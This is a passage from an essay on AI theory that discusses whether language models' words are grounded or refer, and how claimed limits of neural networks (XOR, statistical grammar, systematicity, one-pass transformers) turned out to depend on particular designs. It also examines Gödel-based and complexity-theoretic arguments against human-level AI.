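Coelho Mollo and Millière supply such a theory, and begin by separating five things that researchers call grounding.

| Kind | What connects to what | Example for the word "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation to things in the world | Dogs themselves |
| Sensorimotor | A word to sensory or motor representations | A mental image of a dog |
| Relational | A word to other words | "Pet" and "furry" |
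| Communicative | One speaker's use of a word to another's | Two people agreeing which dog they mean |
| Epistemic | A word to stored information | A database entry about dogs |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, because the other kinds connect one representation to another. They don't explain what makes a mental image of a dog, or the database entry, about dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit. In the experiments with pictures, matching a text model to a vision model gives sensorimotor grounding at most, and what connects the vision model to the world is still unexplained.

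They then take two conditions for referential grounding from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state represents by its function. First, the state must carry information about something in the world through a chain of causes, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, it must have been kept because it carries that information. The second condition makes error possible. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping kept earlier hearts in existence, so a heart that stops pumping has failed. Similarly, a cell in the visual system that evolved to detect edges is in error if it fires when there is no edge.

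Language models meet the first condition indirectly. Dogs affect the people who write about them, and what those people write affects the model. People rely on such chains too. Most people who talk about enriched uranium, for example, have never been near any.

The argument about the second condition starts from posttraining. Suppose judges prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" as an answer about the capital of Australia because it is true. Training then strengthens whatever internal states led to "Canberra". Over many questions, training keeps the states that carry information about the facts, and keeps them because they carry it. Carrying that information becomes their function, so if the system later answers "Sydney", it fails by a standard outside language.

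Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that pretraining can be enough for reference in limited domains. The Othello network kept track of the board because this was an efficient way to predict the next move. They claim only that some of such a system's states are about something regardless of who interprets them, not that it understands anything or has a mind.

Jumbly Grindrod, another philosopher, objected in 2024 that posttraining is a fairly marginal procedure, and that it would be odd if meaning depended on it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have meaning does not depend on how impressive the system is. A simple animal can have states about its food, while an elaborate machine may have no states about anything. This answers Grindrod, but it also means that reference, as they conceive it, explains little of what makes language models useful.

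### Why a camera or a body is not enough

On this account, a model can refer without images or a body, since text and human judgements can satisfy both conditions. Having images or a body is also not enough for a model to refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. They think its training rewarded only correct matching. They also discuss SayCan, a Google system in which a language model broke instructions into steps for a robot. The robot's successes and failures never changed the language model's weights, so connecting the model to a robot did not help its words refer to the world.

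The SayCan example is convincing, but the CLIP example is less so. A caption usually matches a photograph because it is true of the scene. If rewarding answers that judges consider true can give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world, then rewarding captions that fit photographs presumably can too.

The difficulty matters less for newer systems. In their commentary on the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which train on images, language and movement together. Training selects some of these systems' internal states because they help the robot complete physical tasks. This satisfies the second condition much more directly than a judge's opinion does.

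### Facts or beliefs about facts

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) turns teleosemantics against Coelho Mollo and Millière. It argues that states in a pretrained model represent which words occur together, and that posttraining redirects them towards human beliefs instead of the world, because judges who rank answers can reward only what they believe to be true. If every judge thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour the states that led to "Sydney".

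This is a serious objection to the argument from human preferences. It applies less well where success doesn't depend on a person's judgment. Developers also train models on programming tasks in which the reward depends on whether the code passes its tests when a computer runs it, and a judge's belief that the code works doesn't affect the result. But such training covers only a small part of the subjects that models produce text about. For most subjects, people's beliefs differ from the facts only where people are wrong, and a theory of this kind needs a way to determine whether a model's internal state has the function of tracking the beliefs or the facts.

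Cojocariu makes a related objection. He argues that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals such as the frog, which goes hungry if it snaps at shadows. A frog's survival depends partly on whether it catches real flies. A language model is judged only by human raters, so in his view its connection to the world comes second-hand, through them.

His positive view goes much further, holding that living things achieve grounding through experience before they have any language. A cat stalking a mouse already has a connection to the mouse, and a child who learns the word "cat" attaches it to a pattern formed by meeting cats. Language models have learned the public pattern of how people use words, but they have no such experience to attach it to.

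He also argues that any theory of grounding is made of words, so it can only produce another description, not grounding itself. This argument proves too much, since a description of digestion may correctly explain how digestion works without digesting anything. His point about the frog does identify a real difference between animals and models trained only on text. Whether that difference matters depends on whether a connection to the world still counts when it is borrowed from others, as most people's connection to uranium is.

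### The first thousand words

Harnad answers that borrowing has to stop somewhere. He accepts that people ground most words indirectly, through other words. Blind people can learn a great deal about colour from what sighted people tell them, because they have grounded enough other words in their own experience of touch and sound. In a study of dictionaries, Harnad and his collaborators found that about 1,000 words can define all the rest. But he insists that a speaker must learn those 1,000 directly, by recognising and handling the things they name, and a model trained on text has not learned any word that way.

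Harnad disagrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about whose contact with the world counts. Both sides agree that a chain of words must eventually lead to someone who has seen an apple. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is enough that the people who wrote the training text had seen one, while Harnad thinks the speaker must have direct experience of the things named by at least a basic vocabulary. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a text-only model differs substantially from the biological case because it depends completely on others.

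Harnad's dictionary example does not settle whether a system trained on text can refer to the world, because a language model learns from more than a dictionary. A dictionary's circular definitions give a learner no clue about which words go with which things, but ordinary text also contains patterns that reflect where cities are and which colours look alike. These patterns cannot give a model the ability to pick out objects, such as an apple on a table, which is what Harnad means by grounding.

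By Stevan Harnad's standard, networks trained only on text have the same problem as symbolic programs, with ungrounded vectors in place of ungrounded symbols. The solution he proposed in 1990 now exists in a simple form, since a vision model can attach the word "zebra" to photographs of zebras. Many current language models also accept images, and some control robots, so fewer and fewer systems fit his description of a "wordbot". He would not yet say that these systems mean what they say, because he asks for a robot that nobody could tell from a person over a lifetime. He also thinks that real understanding involves a feeling of understanding, which no test of ability can detect.

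### Does reference need an intention?

The dispute so far has mostly been about internal states, but a separate one concerns whether the words a model prints refer to anything. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), the philosopher Koch argues that models can inherit the reference of proper names from their training data. The argument draws on Saul Kripke's view that a name refers through a chain of speakers, each of whom picks it up from the one before. On this view, someone can refer to Aristotle after overhearing his name in a café.

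Kripke's chain also requires each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues against Koch that ChatGPT lacks even a remote intention of this kind, and that the chain therefore breaks.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, generalise this to all words. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so her listeners take her to have said something true, but most people would judge that what she said was false. So her words meant what she intended, even though another reading was more natural. They then consider the sentences "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." If a person wrote this, the writer's intention would settle who was wearing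 whose glasses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing would settle it if a language model produced the same sentences, because models have no intentions.

The example of the bat is persuasive, but the claim that models have nothing that plays the same role is partly empirical. Attention lets a model link a pronoun to an earlier noun, and researchers have found internal states that carry information about the people and objects in a text and affect what the model writes next. If a model linked "she" to Maya, and changing that link changed how it continued the story, there would be a fact about which reading it was using. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that such a link is not an intention, because an intention requires beliefs about the audience and a wish to communicate. That view of intention is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on whether models have minds, which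 is at least as hard to settle as whether their words have meaning.

### What an experiment could settle

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model whose random starting weights happen to be identical to those of a fully trained one. The two models would answer every question in the same way. On their theory, only the trained model refers to anything, because only it has a history that gave its states their functions. Benchmarks therefore can't test their positive conclusion any more than they can test Searle's negative one. Cojocariu also holds that no test conducted in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful command of words.

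This is why the success of language models refuted Bender and Koller's predictions but did not affect the Chinese Room argument. To answer Searle, a critic needs a theory on which meaning depends on causes and functions that a running program can have. Teleosemantics is the most developed attempt at such a theory, but it remains disputed for animals as well as machines.

Experiments can still show what a particular state responds to. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that if models' states have content, it may be partly alien, because training can favour features of the world that people have no concept for. A state that researchers label "true" might respond instead to what human raters tend to believe. Both descriptions fit when the raters are right, so researchers have to test the state on questions the raters get wrong.

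## Which limits of neural networks were limits of one design?

Searle meant his argument to cover every program, but many other claims about what machines cannot do began as proofs or arguments that one kind of neural network or statistical model had a certain limit. Other people then repeated the conclusions as if they applied to every kind. This happened with claims about an early network called the perceptron, the statistics of word sequences, the ability to recombine familiar parts, and the number of layers in a transformer.

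### Perceptrons

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s. It has fixed detectors, each of which looks at part of a picture, and one output unit, which fires if the weighted sum of the detectors' signals exceeds a threshold. Training changes only the weights, and it finds weights that perform the task whenever such weights exist. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert asked for which tasks they exist.

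The simplest case in which they don't is "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the detectors just pass on two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. The output unit has weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold t, and it fires if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t. To compute XOR, it has to meet four conditions:

- With both inputs off, it must not fire, so t is at least 0.
- With only the first on, it must fire, so w₁ > t.
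- With only the second on, it must fire, so w₂ > t.
- With both on, it must not fire, so w₁ + w₂ is at most t.

The second and third conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than t, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot succeed.

One hidden layer between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Let hidden unit A fire if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, let hidden unit B fire if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, and let the output unit fire if A − B > 0.5.

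| x₁ | x₂ | A | B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Minsky and Papert's theorems still hold, and they are much more general than the XOR example. XOR is the smallest case of parity, which is whether an odd number of points in a picture are on. The two proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one of its detectors looks at every point. They also proved that if each detector sees only a limited number of points, no perceptron can tell, for pictures of every size, whether a figure is all in one piece.

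Minsky and Papert had no such theorems about networks with several layers of trainable weights. They offered only "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Their guess was reasonable at the time. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units could compute any function in elementary logic, but nobody had a good way to train the hidden layers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized one, backpropagation, and XOR was among the first problems they tried it on.

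Many people nevertheless came to remember the book as proving that neural networks cannot compute XOR. Any network with a suitable hidden layer can compute it, as McCulloch and Pitts's work already implied when the book came out.

### Word sequences and grammar

In the 1950s Noam Chomsky had also proved a limit on machines that produce a sentence word by word and have a fixed number of internal states. No such machine can produce all and only the sentences of English, if English allows unlimited nesting. An "if" needs a later "then", an "either" needs a later "or", and a speaker can put one such pair inside another. With enough nesting, the machine has too few states to record which words it still has to supply. An n-gram model is a machine of this kind, because it predicts each word from only the last few words.

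Chomsky also concluded more broadly that statistical models could explain little about grammar. In a famous example, which Millière and Buckner discuss, he compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but only the first is grammatical. He thought a statistical model would treat them as equally remote from English.

A model that only counts which words have followed which would indeed reject both of Chomsky's sentences, since hardly anyone had written "colorless green" or "ideas green". But a statistical model can also learn to group words that appear in similar contexts. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira trained a simple model of this kind on newspaper text. It predicted each word from only the one before it, yet it gave Chomsky's grammatical sentence a probability about 200,000 times higher than the reversed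 one.

Neural language models can also handle words that depend on each other at a distance. They correctly choose "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are", where a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would choose "is". A model might still get this right because its training text included similar sentences, so some researchers control that text. Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on text in which every verb was right next to its subject. These models still chose the correct verb form in new sentences where many words separated the two. Other researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity. The model then matched verbs to subjects less accurately, which indicates that it had been using that information.

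Language models also produce new sentence structures. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, report that about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training text. Together, these findings refute the claim that a learner cannot get syntax from the statistics of text.

Chomsky's argument about children, known as the poverty of the stimulus, has different premises. The speech that children hear fits many possible grammars, and the correct one is not obviously simpler or more natural than the others. Yet children reliably arrive at it, without explicit correction and without making the mistakes the other grammars would produce. For example, to turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, a child has to move the second "is" to the front. A simpler rule, to move the first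 "is", would give "Is the man who tall is happy?", which children don't say. Chomsky concluded that children are born with constraints specific to language.

Large language models do not directly test this argument, because they are trained on at least ten thousand times as many words as a child hears. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a child hears between 10 million and 100 million words. Models trained on that little text are a better test, though they are much less impressive. Their success would count heavily against Chomsky, but failure would be harder to interpret, because another general-purpose learner might succeed with the same words, and children also learn from what they see and do.

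### Systematicity

Twelve years before his book on abduction, Fodor made another argument, this time against connectionism alone. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), start from the observation that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John". They call this property systematicity. Someone who learned English by memorising a phrase book could easily lack it, since you can learn any entry without learning the rest. Their argument runs as follows:

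1. Thought is systematic, so anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The only good explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement.
3. Symbolic systems build representations out of reusable parts, and connectionist networks do not.
4. So the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought.

Step 3 was true of some networks of the day. In one design, one unit stood for John as the person who loves and another for John as the person who is loved. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that these two units have no more in common with each other than with a unit for "has a handle". Nothing about the network explains why a mind that has one of them should have the other.

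They accepted that a network could be wired to run a symbolic program, as a computer's circuits are. Connectionists therefore face a dilemma. Either their networks fail to explain systematicity, or they explain it only by implementing a symbolic system, in which case the real explanation is the symbolic theory. Neither option limits what a network can do. But many people took the argument as a prediction that networks could not combine familiar parts in new ways, and that prediction can be tested.

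Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether neural networks could carry out commands they had not seen in training. They used SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump twice" or "walk around left", each of which stands for a sequence of actions. They trained recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. When the test commands were a random sample, the best network got almost all of them right. In a harder test, the networks were trained on "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command, but on "jump" only by itself. They then failed almost completely on commands such as "jump twice". They also did badly when the test required longer sequences of actions than any in training.

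A network that could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left". Training on more commands containing "jump" helped, but slowly. With eight different ones in the training set, the best network got 38.3% of the other "jump" commands right, and with 32 it got 88.4%.

Six years later the same two researchers changed the training method. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, call the new method meta-learning for compositionality. The network trains on a long series of small languages instead of one fixed language, and the same words change meaning from one to the next. For each language, it gets a few worked examples and a new command to interpret. It cannot store the meaning of "jump" in its weights, because that meaning will soon change, so it has to learn how to work out meanings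 from examples and combine them.

| SCAN test | Network and training | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Best recurrent network, ordinary training | 99.8% |
| New uses of "jump" | Best recurrent network, ordinary training | 1.2% |
| New uses of "jump" | Transformer, ordinary training | 0.7% |
| New uses of "jump" | Transformer, meta-learning | 99.8% |
| Longer sequences | Best recurrent network, ordinary training | 20.8% |
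| Longer sequences | Transformer, meta-learning | 0% |

The two transformers in the "jump" test have the same architecture, so the failure came from the training and not from neural networks as such. Lake and Baroni also compared a network with 25 people on an invented language whose words stood for coloured circles and for operations on them. People answered correctly 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%, and the network made some of the same kinds of mistake.

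Lake and Baroni announced that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) disagree in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had found most systematic on 100 random commands, varying which word stood for which colour. The network was right every time on 51 commands, some of the time on 24, and never on 25. It could learn a word that meant repeating something two to eight times, the range in its training, but not one that meant repeating it nine times, or even once. On one command, its accuracy was 62% when the new colour was green and 16% when it was yellow.

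These results show that the network learned a narrower skill than Lake and Baroni's headline suggests, though Lake and Baroni had written that the method does not automatically extend to kinds of generalisation the network has not practised. Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that the original challenge was to *explain* why no minds have gaps like the phrase-book learner's, which good scores alone cannot do. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) sets a more practical standard, under which a single network that combines parts correctly would not contradict the two philosophers, but a training method that reliably produced such networks would. The paper finds that meta-learning does not yet do this.

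The symbolic explanation has a weakness too. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede in a footnote that one can write a symbolic system that allows "John loves the girl" and forbids "The girl loves John", but they reply that a designer would have to go out of their way to do so, which makes systematicity the default. That default may matter little when a system learns from real language. In *Getting real about systematicity*, Frank trained a recurrent network and a symbolic grammar on the same 702,412 English sentences, then had both predict the words of 361 sentences from novels. He also swapped words in these sentences to make them ungrammatical. A perfectly systematic model would predict the original sentences well and fail at the first error. Neither model did this, and although the grammar came slightly closer, their predictions were very similar.

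Large language models get further without any special training in recombination. In 2022 *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* reported that such models could solve SCAN from a few worked examples. The examples showed the model how to break a command into parts, so that for "look around right thrice" it first dealt with "look right", then "look around right", and then the whole command. The researchers, not the model, chose this way of dividing the task. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, conclude that a gap between networks and people remains but is smaller than ever. They note that people are not perfectly systematic either, and that small changes of wording can still upset a model.

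A recent test suggests that SCAN was fairly easy in one respect, because its commands already specify what to do and in what order. In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) gave transformers two six-by-six grids of digits and asked for a series of moves, such as shifting a row, that would turn the first into the second. The largest network solved 79.6% of ordinary new problems. It solved 55.3% of problems chosen so that moves partly cancelled or hid one another's effects, and 15.8% of the hardest third of those. When the researchers supplied all the moves but the last, performance returned to roughly its level on ordinary problems. The networks were small, with at most 88 million weights, and were trained from scratch, so the scores are evidence about this kind of training and not about the best current models.

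As a claim about what networks can do, the argument has failed for new uses of known words, and it applies to fewer and fewer other cases. Fodor and Pylyshyn's own question, why human thought is systematic, is still open. Researchers have found mechanisms inside transformers that bind names to their properties, somewhat like variables in a program. If such mechanisms explain the behaviour, Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that the network implements symbols after all. That would save their theory of the mind, but it wouldn't matter to an engineer, since the network would have learned the symbolic system by itself.

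### What a transformer can do in one pass

A transformer has the same number of layers whether its input is ten tokens long or a million. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that this limits what it can compute in a single pass, assuming that the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A circuit of threshold units can compute anything such a transformer computes in one pass, using a fixed number of layers and a number of units that grows only polynomially with the input's length. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that these circuits can solve TC⁰.

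These threshold units work like the output unit of a perceptron. Two layers of them are enough for parity, but a fixed number of layers is probably not enough for some tasks in which each step depends on the one before. In one such task, someone reads out a long list of swaps, such as "first and third", for five cups in a row, and the solver must say where each cup ends up. With four cups, a method in TC⁰ works for a list of any length. With five, such a method would imply that TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it. Most theorists doubted that the two were equal, but nobody had disproved it when Merrill and Sabharwal wrote. The theorem about transformers is proved, but applying it to the cups depends on the conjecture that the two classes differ.

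It would be easy to conclude that transformers cannot follow a long series of steps. But the theorem covers a single pass, and a language model makes a new pass for every token it writes. It can therefore write down the order of the cups after each swap:

1. At the start, the order is A B C D E.
2. After swapping the first and third, it is C B A D E.
3. After swapping the third and fifth, it is C B E D A.

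Each line requires only the previous line and the next swap, which a few layers can handle, and a list of a thousand swaps takes a thousand lines. Researchers call such written steps a chain of thought. In a second paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the benefit depends on how the number of steps grows with the input's length. If it grows only with the logarithm of the length, the steps add little. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can solve the cup problem. If it can grow as any polynomial, a transformer can solve every problem in P, the class of tractable problems.

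This result shows only that suitable weights exist, and training still has to find them. But developers now routinely train models to write out long reasoning before they answer, so the limit on a single pass no longer matters for most purposes, though it still applies when a model has to answer at once. The limit may also partly explain why Qi's networks did badly, since they wrote down their moves but not the grids in between.

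### The premise that people dropped

All four claims went wrong in much the same way. Each original proof or argument needed a premise about one design or one way of using it, and people repeated the conclusion without that premise.

| What people concluded | The premise they left out |
|---|---|
| Neural networks cannot compute XOR | Only one layer of weights can learn |
| Statistics cannot capture grammar | The model only counts sequences of particular words |
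| Networks cannot recombine familiar parts | Nothing in the design or the training makes the parts reusable |
| Transformers cannot follow many steps | The model has to answer in one pass |

The mistake is easy to make because the design in question is often the only one anybody knows how to train at the time. People also still make it by analogy with older models. Guerzhoy observes that sceptics often base their intuitions about language models on perceptrons or n-gram models. He thinks Emily Bender and colleagues did this in their well-known 2021 paper describing language models as "stochastic parrots", since they compared the models to n-grams and described them as stitching together pieces of text. He adds that such intuitions are arguably right about a network early in its training but become less accurate as training goes on.

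Removing the premise of an impossibility argument does not show that the task is feasible. In 1969, knowing that a hidden layer could compute XOR gave nobody a reason to expect machines that translate French. Building those required backpropagation, far more data, faster computers and several decades of work. Meta-learning removed the obstacle in the "jump" test but still got every one of the longer sequences wrong.

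## Do Gödel's theorem and complexity theory rule out human-level AI?

Engineers overcame the perceptron's limit by adding a hidden layer, and the transformer's limit by letting it write out its steps. Other arguments apply to every possible program, so no change of design can refute them, and their critics have to look for a false premise instead. The best-known of these arguments comes from logic, and others come from complexity theory and from claims about what mathematics can model.

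### Lucas and Penrose

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules of proof that a computer could apply. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, a statement G that is equivalent to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, because F can check proofs. F would then prove both G and its negation. So if F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true.

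The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that minds are therefore not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. It goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose some computer could prove exactly what a human mathematician can. Then some formal system F captures everything the mathematician can prove.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel statement G, although G is true.
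3. The mathematician can see that F is consistent.
4. So the mathematician can see that G is true, which F cannot prove.
5. This contradicts the supposition, and the same reasoning works for every F, so no computer can match the mathematician.

Step 2 is a theorem, and the dispute is about step 3. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that Gödel's proof shows only that *if* F is consistent, G is true. F can also prove that conditional. To go beyond F and conclude that G is true, the mathematician must know that F is consistent, and Gödel also showed that a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency.

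Most mathematicians are confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent. But a system that captured everything a mathematician could prove might be as long and unreadable as the weights of a large neural network, and nobody could tell by looking at it whether it was consistent. Experts have been wrong about much shorter systems. Gottlob Frege spent years working out axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction.

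In his second book, Penrose tries to avoid inspecting F. Suppose that a mathematician is certain that her own reasoning is sound, and assumes for the sake of argument that F captures it. She can then conclude that F is sound, and that the larger system made of F plus that assumption is sound too. It follows that the larger system's Gödel statement is true. But the larger system cannot prove that statement, even though it was meant to capture everything she could infer from the assumption. Penrose concluded that the assumption is false for every F. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that her certainty causes the contradiction, because the idea that a reasoner can know its own reasoning to be sound leads to a contradiction even without assuming that the reasoner is a computer.

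People also have limits of this kind. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but nobody would conclude that they have a superior kind of mind. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies incompleteness to language models and to the programs that check their output, also grants that human mathematicians have the same limit if we model them as finite formal systems.

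Alan Turing had argued more simply in 1947 that the theorems restrict machines that never make mistakes, but leave open how intelligent a machine could be if it sometimes made them. Language models and mathematicians both make many mistakes.

As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose allows that thinking may be computation in some broader sense, but not a kind that a Turing machine could carry out. Penrose looked for the difference in undiscovered physics involving quantum effects inside brain cells. But his main reason for thinking that such physics must exist was the Gödel argument, so the physics can't support step 3.

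### The proofs of 2026

Computers can do original mathematics, contrary to any reading of Gödel's theorem that rules it out. According to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), an amateur named Liam Price used ChatGPT in the first half of 2026 to solve a 60-year-old problem about sets of whole numbers, and the main idea came from the model. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

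On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Roughly, this asks whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. The answer is no, and the paper constructs a counterexample. A formal version of the argument passed computer proof checkers, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) describes in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

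Gödel's theorem never ruled out computers finding formal proofs. A formal proof is a finite string of symbols, and a computer could in principle find any such proof by going through all possible strings in order. That would take far too long, so the achievement was finding the proofs in a reasonable time. Lucas's argument implies only that each consistent machine will be unable to prove its own Gödel statement.

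The results do weaken one reason for believing Penrose, the idea that deep mathematical discoveries require an insight no program could have. Programs on ordinary computers now make such discoveries, so the fact that people make them too is no longer evidence that brains do something non-computable.

A program's success at proving theorems is not evidence that brains are computers either, since a person and a program can reach the same theorem in different ways. Penrose could still maintain that people see truths beyond every formal system, and no list of problems solved by machines can refute that. The argument is still poor, because nobody has given a good reason to accept step 3.

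### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Someone can accept that thinking is computation and still doubt that anyone could build a thinking machine. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that creating human-level AI by learning from data is possible in principle but would take an infeasible amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions:

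- A string of n binary digits describes each situation, and another string describes each behaviour.
- Dr Ingenia can draw examples at will. Each pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and none contains errors.
- Any learning method is allowed, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- The task is to find a program, no longer than a fixed limit K, that picks a humanlike behaviour slightly more often than guessing would.

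"Slightly" means by at least 1/n^d, for some fixed d. If one of two possible behaviours is right, guessing succeeds half the time, so with n = 1,000 and d = 1 the program would have to be right at least 50.1% of the time. The learning method only needs a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

To show that this is intractable, van Rooij's team use a technique called reduction. They show that a fast solution would also solve another problem that is already known to be hard. In that problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, you can draw examples that each consist of a string x and a single digit y. Somebody guarantees that one of two things is true. Either some fast program of at most a certain length always predicts y from x, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. You have to say which. The reduction has five steps:

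1. Suppose that a fast learning method solves Dr Ingenia's problem.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour.
3. Test the program it finds on new examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program beats guessing, the answer is "perfect", and otherwise it is "chance". Either way, you have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.
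5. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so no such learning method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may seem humanlike in casual tests but will fail rigorous ones. They add that developers could not avoid this by building capacities such as language and planning separately and then joining them, because that would also be a fast way of solving the whole problem.

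### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof goes wrong at step 2. (The reply came out in 2026 in the same journal as the original paper.) The learning method was supposed to work on examples of human behaviour, but step 2 gives it examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow almost any pattern. A method that learns human behaviour well may be useless on those.

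The paper uses the letter D for both an arbitrary distribution and the distribution of human behaviour. The proof works if D can be any distribution, but then it shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Nobody has shown that Perfect-vs-Chance reduces to the problem when D is the distribution of human behaviour.

Guerzhoy illustrates the gap by replacing "human behaviour" throughout the proof with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no program can learn to label those photographs, but neural networks learned to do so in 2012. It would even rule out learning whether a picture is brighter or darker than medium grey.

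The paper does contain a partial answer. Van Rooij's team require D to be a distribution that a fast process could generate, and if thinking is computation, human behaviour presumably meets that condition. But so do many distributions that are nothing like human behaviour. For example, a program can quickly scramble strings with a cryptographic function so that no feasible method could learn the pattern. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is similarly hard to learn.

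Step 5 relies on a theorem from Hirahara (2022), *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, which proved that a version of Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. In the proof's "perfect" cases, y is again a matter of parity, since it depends on whether an odd number of certain digits in x are 1. It is easy to find *some* rule that fits the examples, using the school method for solving simultaneous equations. The hard part is deciding whether a very short program could express such a rule, which the developer of a language model with billions of weights doesn't need to know. This is not the argument's main flaw, though, because if standard cryptography is secure, learning arbitrary patterns is hard even for someone who can use long programs.

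The theorem sounds strong because it is supposed to rule out even modest improvements on guessing, but that also counts against applying it to people. Language models predict the next word of human text far better than guessing would. No finite success strictly contradicts the theorem, because it is about what happens as n grows. But van Rooij's team say that existing systems already fail to meet even this low standard, which is hard to believe of a model that can hold a conversation.

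Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour must include patterns that are impossible to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. They can do more with pen and paper, but then their written steps could be part of the data, which may make learning easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, learning becomes impossible for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence.

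A repaired proof would also need to define "humanlike" exactly and account for learning methods that suit their subject, as the networks that first did well on ImageNet suited photographs. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is unlearnable, though Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown the opposite.

### What happens when a hardness assumption fails

Even the part of the proof that works depends on an unproved conjecture. Hirahara's reductions involve random choices, so the proof that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable has to assume that no fast randomised method can solve every problem in NP (written NP ⊄ BPP). This assumption implies P ≠ NP, the conjecture behind the results on abduction, but P ≠ NP is not known to imply it.

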